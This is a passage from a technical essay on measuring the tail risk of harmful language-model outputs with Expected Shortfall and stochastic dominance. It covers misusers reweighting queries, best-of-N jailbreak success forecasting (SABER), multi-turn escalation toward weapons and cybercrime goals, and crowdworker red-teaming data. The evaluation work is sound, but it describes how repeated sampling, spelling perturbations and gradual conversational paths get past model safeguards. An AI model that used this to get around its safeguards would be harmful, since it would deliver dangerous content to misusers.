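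Zhou's protocol sets five conditions for comparing the tail shapes of two models. Their means must be practically equal, and so must their ES at 0.9. Each must have enough losses above the threshold, the fitted curve must match the data, and the estimated shape must stay nearly the same when the threshold moves. A difference then counts only if it is larger than 0.1 and the confidence intervals don't overlap. At the 97th percentile, one pair of models had a difference of 0.139 and met every condition except stability. The pair did not do so at any of the four other thresholds, so reporting only the 97th percentile would have led to a false discovery.

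No pair passed the full protocol. This isn't strong evidence that tail shapes never differ, because only one pair had sufficiently similar means and ES, and in simulations the protocol detected a true difference of 0.1 less than half the time. Zhou acknowledges that he hasn't yet shown that a genuine difference between real models can pass the protocol. The protocol is still a sensible minimum standard for claims about unseen harm based on a fitted tail.

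### If harm has no finite mean

Suppose the probability of a loss above x is 1/x for every x above 1. Losses ten times as large are then a tenth as likely, so each tenfold range of losses adds the same amount to the mean. Since there are infinitely many such ranges, the mean is infinite.

If the mean loss is infinite, ES is infinite at every level below 1. This is because the mean combines the average loss below the cut-off, which is always finite, with the average loss above it, which is ES.

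SSD also can't rank two models that both have infinite means. The condition ES_p(X) ≤ ES_p(Y) then has infinity on both sides at every level below 1, so each model dominates the other, even if one causes harm a thousand times as often. Adjusted ES is undefined because it subtracts one infinite number from another. A model with a finite mean and a largest possible loss would dominate any model with an infinite mean, however much harm the first model caused in ordinary use.

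First-order dominance still works even if the means don't exist, because every quantile below 1 is finite. If one model exceeds each level of loss half as often as another, it dominates in first order. But many pairs of models, such as A and Z, will remain unranked.

The average of any finite set of losses is finite, so an evaluator can't directly observe an infinite mean in a sample. When the mean is infinite, the sample average tends to keep growing as the evaluator collects more data. With the 1/x tail, it is typically almost twice as high in a sample of a million as in a sample of a thousand. Two evaluators who test the same model with different sample sizes would report different ES values, and a comparison between models could depend mainly on which sample happened to contain the largest loss.

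Harm to people can't be infinite, because the number of people is finite. An evaluator can therefore set a maximum loss, which makes the mean and ES finite, but the results may depend heavily on that maximum. With the 1/x tail, raising the maximum from a million to eight billion raises ES at the 0.99 level from about 1,020 to about 1,920. If the probability of exceeding x is 1/√x, a heavier tail, the same change raises ES from 190,000 to about 18 million.

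The largest possible loss can also change whether one model dominates another. For example, one model might have the 1/x tail while a second causes a loss of exactly 10 in every use. If the first model's largest possible loss is 1,000, its mean loss is about 7.9 and neither model dominates. If its largest possible loss is a million, its mean loss is about 14.8 and the second model dominates. The first model's loss probabilities below 1,000 are the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't determine which case is true from a test in which no loss reaches 1,000.

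## Misusers who choose their queries

A random sample of traffic reflects what users normally ask. Misusers look for queries that produce harm and can repeat any they find. Expected Shortfall and dominance account for part of this behaviour, because Expected Shortfall equals the highest average loss that a limited change in the mix of cases can produce.

### Expected Shortfall as a worst mix

Suppose a misuser could make any case in Z's distribution up to 20 times as common. The most harmful choice would raise the share of cases with a loss of 100 from 1% to 20% and the share with a loss of 10 from 2% to 40%, leaving 40% of cases harmless. The average loss would be 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 24, which equals Z's ES at 0.95.

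In general, let P be the original distribution and Q a changed one. Then

ES_p(L) = max E_Q[L], over every Q with Q(i) ≤ P(i) / (1 − p) for each case i

The cap is a factor of 20 at p = 0.95 and a factor of 100 at p = 0.99. Herdegen and Munari (2023), in *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall*, prove that Expected Shortfall is the highest average loss under any permitted Q. Their proof covers any loss with a finite mean and uses little more than basic properties of quantiles. When there are finitely many possible losses, the worst Q gives the largest losses as much weight as the cap allows, until the weights add up to 1. Any other permitted Q puts less weight on large losses and more on small ones, so its average can't be higher.

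The formula also implies that ES is subadditive, because the worst case for a sum of two losses uses a single Q for both, while the worst case for each loss alone can use a different Q.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) uses the fact that, on a sample, the worst mix is always a plain average over some subset of the cases. With 1,000 scored cases, nobody who picks 50 of them can get an average above ES at 0.95. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) points out that finding the worst mix is a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem. An evaluator can therefore easily add restrictions, for example that no topic may more than triple its share.

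If model A second-order dominates model Z, the highest average harm a misuser can cause by changing the mix of queries is no higher with A than with Z. This holds for any cap on how much more common the misuser can make each case, whether twofold or a thousandfold.

A case is a query together with its answer, but misusers choose only the query. This makes no difference if each query always leads to the same loss. However, suppose a model J causes a loss of 100 with a probability of 1% on every query. Its ES at 0.99 is 100, but its average loss is 1 whichever queries a misuser chooses. ES therefore overstates what a misuser can expect to achieve with J in one try per query.

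The ranking of two models can be wrong for the same reason. A model that always causes a loss of 100 on 0.9% of queries, and never on the rest, dominates J but does far worse against a misuser who finds those queries. An evaluator should calculate ES from each query's average loss when comparing models against misusers who choose queries and try each one once, but not when comparing them for ordinary use.

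### Queries with no weight

The cap is a multiple of each query's original probability, so a query with zero probability stays at zero however high the cap is. If users invent a new way around a model's safeguards after the evaluator has drawn the sample, no reweighting of that sample includes it. Two models with identical ES profiles could respond to it very differently.

Very rare queries are nearly as hard to cover. At the 0.99 level, reweighting can raise a query's share of uses from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. If the query causes a loss of 1,000, it adds at most 0.1 to ES, but a misuser who sends only that query causes a loss of 1,000 every time. Covering this misuser requires a cap of a million, or p = 0.999999. Full dominance includes this level in theory, but a sample of realistic size would probably miss the query.

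### One shift for both models

Even when a sample contains every relevant query, dominance compares A's worst mix with Z's worst mix, and these can be different mixes. Suppose each query always produces the same loss, and A and Z fail on different queries. A then has a loss of 10 on 4.5% of queries where Z has no loss. If those queries grow to half of all traffic and the rest shrink in proportion, the averages become

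A: 0.5 × 10 + (0.5 / 0.955) × 0.005 × 100 ≈ 5.3
Z: (0.5 / 0.955) × 1.2 ≈ 0.6

A is now more than eight times as harmful as Z, although it dominates Z on the original traffic. This is consistent with dominance, which compares each system on its own worst mix of queries. The shift makes some queries about 11 times as common. If no query can increase by more than that, Z's worst mix has an average loss of about 13.3, and A's has 10.6.

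A much smaller shift would remove A's advantage in the mean. If a quarter of the queries on which Z's loss is 100 disappeared, Z's total loss would fall by 0.25, which is equal to A's advantage.

How much this matters depends on why the queries change. Misusers who probe whichever model is in use will find that model's weaknesses, so comparing A and Z each on its own worst mix of queries suits this case well. But if the change has an outside cause, such as a new kind of fraud, the developer will face the same queries whichever model it releases.

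For outside changes, the evaluator can apply the reweighting formula to the difference in losses on each query. A is no worse than Z under any common shift within the cap exactly when

ES_p(A − Z) ≤ 0

This condition is far stricter than dominance. At p = 0.95, ES of the difference is 19, so A fails badly. As p approaches 1, the condition requires A to be no worse on any query, and hardly any new model would meet it. Entesari and Fazlyab's limit on how many prompts may get worse is a less strict way to compare models prompt by prompt. An evaluator could also apply the condition only at a low level such as 0.5, where no query's frequency may more than double, though A would fail even there.

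### Many independent uses

Misusers seldom stop after one try. If each try is an independent draw from the loss distribution, dominance survives any number of them.

The proof replaces one loss at a time. Suppose X dominates Y, and consider the total loss of several independent uses of Y. Hold all but one of them fixed at a combined value s. As *Stochastic dominance of sums of risks under dependence conditions* defines the order for losses, X dominates Y when E[u(X)] ≤ E[u(Y)] for every increasing convex u. The function x ↦ u(x + s) is increasing and convex too, so

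E[u(X + s)] ≤ E[u(Y + s)]

This holds for every s, so it also holds on average over s. Replacing that one Y with an X therefore never makes the total worse for a risk-averse evaluator, and the same step can be repeated until every Y is replaced. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) gives the one-step argument for first-order dominance and notes that the second-order case is analogous.

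The same argument applies to the worst loss in a series of tries. If the other losses are fixed and m is the largest of them, x ↦ u(max(x, m)) is again increasing and convex. Over 100 independent uses, the probability of at least one loss of 100 is 39% for A and 63% for Z, and the average worst loss is about 45 for A and 67 for Z.

The agent that calls two copies of A failed against a single use of Z, but the result also implies that it would pass against two independent uses.

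### Many tries at one query

The proof fails if the tries share a query, because each result then gives information about the others. A query that has just produced a harmful answer is likely to do so again.

Model K always causes a loss of 100 on 1.5% of queries and never on the others. The table compares J and K by the chance that a misuser gets at least one harmful answer.

| What the misuser does | J | K |
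|---|---|---|
| Sends one random query once | 1% | 1.5% |
| Sends 100 different random queries | 63% | 78% |
| Sends one random query 100 times | 63% | 1.5% |
| Sends a query known to work on K, once | 1% | 100% |

J dominates K on single draws, even in first order, and stays ahead over 100 independent queries, as the proof implies. But K is far safer over 100 tries at the same query. It is already safer by the second try, when J's chance of having failed reaches 1.99%.

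The right measure also depends on whether repeated harm adds up. Somebody who wants working instructions needs only one success, so the worst answer in the series is a reasonable measure of the harm. For abusive messages sent to many people, the total may be more appropriate. J still dominates K on totals, since 100 tries at one query lead to an average total of 100 for J and 150 for K, and K's harm is concentrated in a few very large totals. But dominance on single draws doesn't always carry over to totals. If K failed on 0.9% of queries instead of 1.5%, it would dominate J on single draws but not on totals, because 0.9% of its series would have a total loss of 10,000.

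Dominance does survive repetition if one model dominates the other on every single query. That is a lot to ask, and neither J nor K meets it. A more practical remedy is to change the unit. The evaluator treats a series of N tries at one query as a single case, takes the worst loss in the series, and tests dominance for several values of N. For each query q,

P(worst loss > x | q) = 1 − (1 − P(L > x | q))^N

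so a good estimate of each query's loss distribution is enough, and there is no need to run every series.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) sorts prompts into three groups: those that are reliably safe, those that fail even when the model always picks the most probable word, and those where only random sampling reveals the failure. Stronger models with more safety training had very few prompts in the second group and a great many in the third, which makes these real models more like J than K. This fits the finding by Angell and colleagues that repeated sampling can reverse the ranking of two models. Safety training seems to remove failures that show up in a single test more thoroughly than failures that take many tries to find.

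If that is right, limits on repetition become more valuable. A developer who stops a user after ten tries at the same harmful request reduces J's failure rate from 63% to about 10%, but does not reduce K's. The limit is also hard to enforce against someone with many accounts or a copy of an open model.

### Forecasting a thousand tries

Running every query thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called SABER to forecast the result from fewer tries.

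A simple forecast uses each request's observed success rate. If a request succeeds in 2 of 100 tries, its estimated elicitation probability is 2%, and the estimated chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.98^1,000. But if a request has no successes in 100 tries, this method forecasts a zero chance of success over any number of tries.

SABER instead assumes that the elicitation probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. The evaluator chooses the α and β that best explain the observed numbers of successes. For large N, the share of requests with at least one success is then approximately

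1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In practice the researchers mostly start from the success rate S(n) that they measured after n tries and use the model only to extend it:

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^α

Suppose half the requests have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.4. The share still holding out after 1,000 tries is 0.5 × 0.1^0.4, or about 20%, so the forecast success rate is 80%. A larger α means that success spreads faster. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

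The test used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, three automated attack methods, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. SABER used 100 tries per request to forecast the success rate after 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The average error was about 2.9 points with only 40 of the requests.

This is an impressive improvement, but the conditions were favourable. In six of the twelve combinations the true rate was above 97%, which left little room for error, and the forecast reached only ten times as far as the data. SABER also underestimated the rate in nine of the twelve combinations, by up to 6 points, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates when assessing safety.

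The results confirm that an attack's success on a single try poorly predicts its success over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes the spelling and capitalization of a request did worse than a trained attack model on the first try but overtook it by the 15th.

Repeated tries also make it more likely that a judge will wrongly record a success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, 63% of requests that never draw a harmful answer will appear to have succeeded after 1,000 tries. The two judges in the experiment differed by up to 10 points on the same attack and model, so the choice of judge often mattered more than the forecasting error.

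The Beta model also implies that every request eventually succeeds, which is false for a request that a filter always blocks. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on how many answers a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one, without assuming a particular distribution. A bound is less informative than a full curve, but it is safer to rely on when nobody knows whether the curve is right.

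Feng and colleagues describe α and β as properties of the chosen set of requests, so both may change if the requests do. Their forecast extrapolates to more tries but not to new kinds of request. Like most forecasts of rare harm, it also leaves out severity, which is needed to calculate ES.

### Certifying risk over conversations

Many misusers neither repeat a query nor send unrelated ones. They hold a conversation, where each message can build on the last answer.

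Small risks also add up over a conversation. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety in long conversations, derives a lower bound on the total risk. If every turn has at least a 0.1% chance of failure when no earlier turn has failed, the chance of a failure within 50 turns is at least about 4.9%. Similarly, an evaluator who can certify only a 99% chance that each turn is safe can, by multiplying these probabilities, certify just a 61% chance that all 50 turns are safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by grouping similar turns and tracking how a model's safety margin changes during the conversation.

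Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, take a more direct approach. They define a probability distribution over whole sequences of queries, draw sequences from it, and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of a catastrophic answer. For each of 68 harmful goals involving chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, they prepared 100 related but milder queries and linked those with similar meanings. They then defined four distributions:

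- random queries, some with added text meant to defeat the safeguards
- a path through linked queries
- a path that has to end close to the harmful goal
- a path that adapts when the model refuses

For each goal and distribution they drew 50 sequences, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows the median 95% interval for cybercrime.

| Model | Random queries with added text | Path ending near the goal |
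|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 31–60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 43–72% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 53–81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 54–81% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse on the path that ended near the goal, while DeepSeek-R1 did somewhat better. Comparisons between models can also change. On the chemical and biological goals, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large had identical intervals of 55–82% with random queries. With the adaptive path, the intervals were 21–49% for DeepSeek-R1 and 45–74% for Mistral Large. The failure rate for conversations therefore depends on the chosen distribution, as it does for single queries.

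The researchers also sent each query on its own. For DeepSeek-R1, the certified lower bound exceeded the single-query failure rate by more than 5 points in 157 of 160 cybercrime tests. Part of this gap is expected because a sequence has several chances to fail. The bound exceeded the failure rate for fixed five-query conversations by more than 5 points in only 22 of the 160 tests. Fixed conversations can miss risk, but most of these tests didn't provide evidence that they had.

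Fifty sequences are far too few to show that catastrophes are rare. Even if none of the 50 leads to a catastrophe, the confidence interval for the catastrophe rate extends to 7.1%.

The upper limit also weakens if misusers can make the harmful sequences more common than they are under the chosen distribution. By the reweighting formula, a limit of 7.1% becomes 71% if those sequences are ten times as common. At 15 times, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

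*BEAVER* (2025) calculates firm bounds on the probability that each prompt elicits a forbidden output, without sampling answers, and then uses 300 randomly drawn adversarial prompts to estimate how common risky prompts are. In a privacy test, a prompt counted as risky if the model revealed a leaked email address with a probability above 10%. For each of five models, at least 42% of prompts were risky, with 95% confidence. The five intervals overlapped, so the test couldn't show that any model was safer than another. At the 10% threshold, a misuser who tried a risky prompt 22 times would have a more than 90% chance of getting the address at least once.

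### Why a red team isn't a sample of users

A red team is a group of people who try to make a model misbehave. It finds harmful queries that would take years to appear in random traffic, but an ES calculated from its results would reflect the red team's behavior more than the users'.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic study, collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers who were asked to "make the AI behave badly" in open-ended conversations. The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. We can't use this percentage to estimate how often users encounter harm, because the workers were all trying to cause it.

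The success rate of paid workers' attacks doesn't estimate the success rate of real misusers. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Workers earned money per completed task, and some saved time by filling in a template with different words. If a test contains 1,000 attacks with 350 successes, and one worker adds 1,000 failed attacks from a template, the success rate falls from 35% to 17.5% without any change in the model. The interface also showed two answers at every turn and asked the worker to pick the more harmful one, which gave each attack twice as many chances to succeed as a user would have.

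The collection of nearly 39,000 deliberate attacks was incomplete. The models could write computer code, but nobody tried to get malicious code from them. In informal tests, the researchers also found that asking a model to play a malicious character could work as an attack, but the published data had no attacks of this type. Reweighting the data would therefore still have left them out.

Reusing old attacks on a new model also biases the comparison. Suppose the test set consists of queries on which Z caused harm. Z fails on all of them by construction, and A, which fails on different queries, looks perfect. A test set of A's failures would give the opposite result. A fair comparison needs either queries that were not chosen based on one model's answers or a new red team effort of the same size against each model. Ganguli and colleagues did the latter in part by assigning workers to models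 at random and letting them adapt to each model's answers.

Red-team results are still good evidence that a failure is possible. A single success with a loss of 1,000 shows that the model's largest possible loss is at least 1,000, however many attempts it took. If Z can't cause a loss that large, the model doesn't dominate Z under any query distribution that includes the successful query. But the results lack a weight for each query. Prevalence can supply these weights for ordinary use, but not for misusers who will change their behaviour once they learn what works.

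### Expected Shortfall over a set of mixes

Since nobody knows the right weights, the evaluator can calculate ES under several plausible query distributions and report the highest:

robust ES_p(L) = max ES_p(L under Q), over every Q in the chosen set

The set might include ordinary traffic, traffic after a surge in one topic, and a mix that gives some weight to red-team queries. This mix includes queries that never appear in ordinary traffic, so reweighting that traffic could not add them.

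If the set contains every mix that makes no case more than k times as common, robust ES at level p equals ordinary ES at level 1 − (1 − p)/k. This is because ES at level p already increases the weight of the worst cases by a factor of up to 1/(1 − p), and the cap of k multiplies that factor. For example, robust ES at 0.95 with a fivefold cap equals ordinary ES at 0.99. A model that dominates the benchmark also has lower robust ES than the benchmark for every set of this kind.

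A more realistic set might keep most traffic as it is and let only a share ε come from misusers. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) studies this kind of set, for which the worst average loss is

(1 − ε) · E[L] + ε · ES_p(L)

Suppose misusers can make cases up to 100 times as common, so that p = 0.99. If they account for 5% of traffic, the worst average is 3.7 for A, 6.1 for Z and 6.5 for B. If they account for 0.5%, it is 1.2 for A, 1.7 for Z and 1.6 for B. B is better than Z when misusers make up less than about 1.1% of traffic. A is the best of the three at any share because it has the lowest mean and the lowest ES.

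Robust ES has the same weakness as dominance when both models face one shift. At the 0.95 level, the earlier shift towards A's weak queries gives:

| Query mix | ES of A | ES of Z |
|---|---|---|
| Original traffic | 19 | 24 |
| A's weak queries at half of traffic | 14.7 | 12.6 |
| Higher of the two | 19 | 24 |

A has the lower robust ES but does worse than Z on the shifted traffic. An evaluator worried about outside changes should compare the models separately under each mix and require the new one to pass every comparison, which means that Burzoni and colleagues' condition for dominance must hold for each mix.

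Sometimes a developer knows how common two risk factors are but not how often they coincide. Suppose 1% of users are malicious, 1% of queries concern dangerous chemistry, and a loss of 100 occurs only when a malicious user asks such a query. If the two are independent, this happens once in 10,000 uses, and ES at 0.99 is 1. If malicious users send all the chemistry queries and nothing else, ES is 100. *Maximum Spectral Measures of Risk with given Risk Factor Marginal Distributions* (2020) studies the highest ES consistent with separately known distributions, which here is 100. A developer who can measure the overlap has good reason to do so, since ES differs by a factor of 100 between the two cases.

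Another type of set contains every distribution within a certain distance of the sample, including ones with cases that the sample lacks. *Consistency of Distributionally Robust Risk- and Chance-Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2020) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If the evaluator measures distance in units of loss and sets no maximum loss, allowing a distance of θ raises the worst-case ES by θ/(1 − p). An average movement of 0.1 adds 10 to ES at 0.99 and 100 at 0.999. This increase is the same for every model, so it can make a model fail a fixed limit but never changes which of two models dominates.

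Measuring the distance between queries would treat the models differently, but it requires a rule for how much the loss can change between similar queries. Angell and colleagues' tests of paraphrases suggest that this change can be very large.

A set of query mixes can also be too broad to be useful. If it includes, for each model, a mix consisting only of that model's most harmful query, then all models that can cause the maximum loss tie at the maximum score. The evaluator therefore has to leave some mixes out, and a misuser may later choose one of them. Publishing the list of mixes before the test at least lets outsiders point out what is missing.
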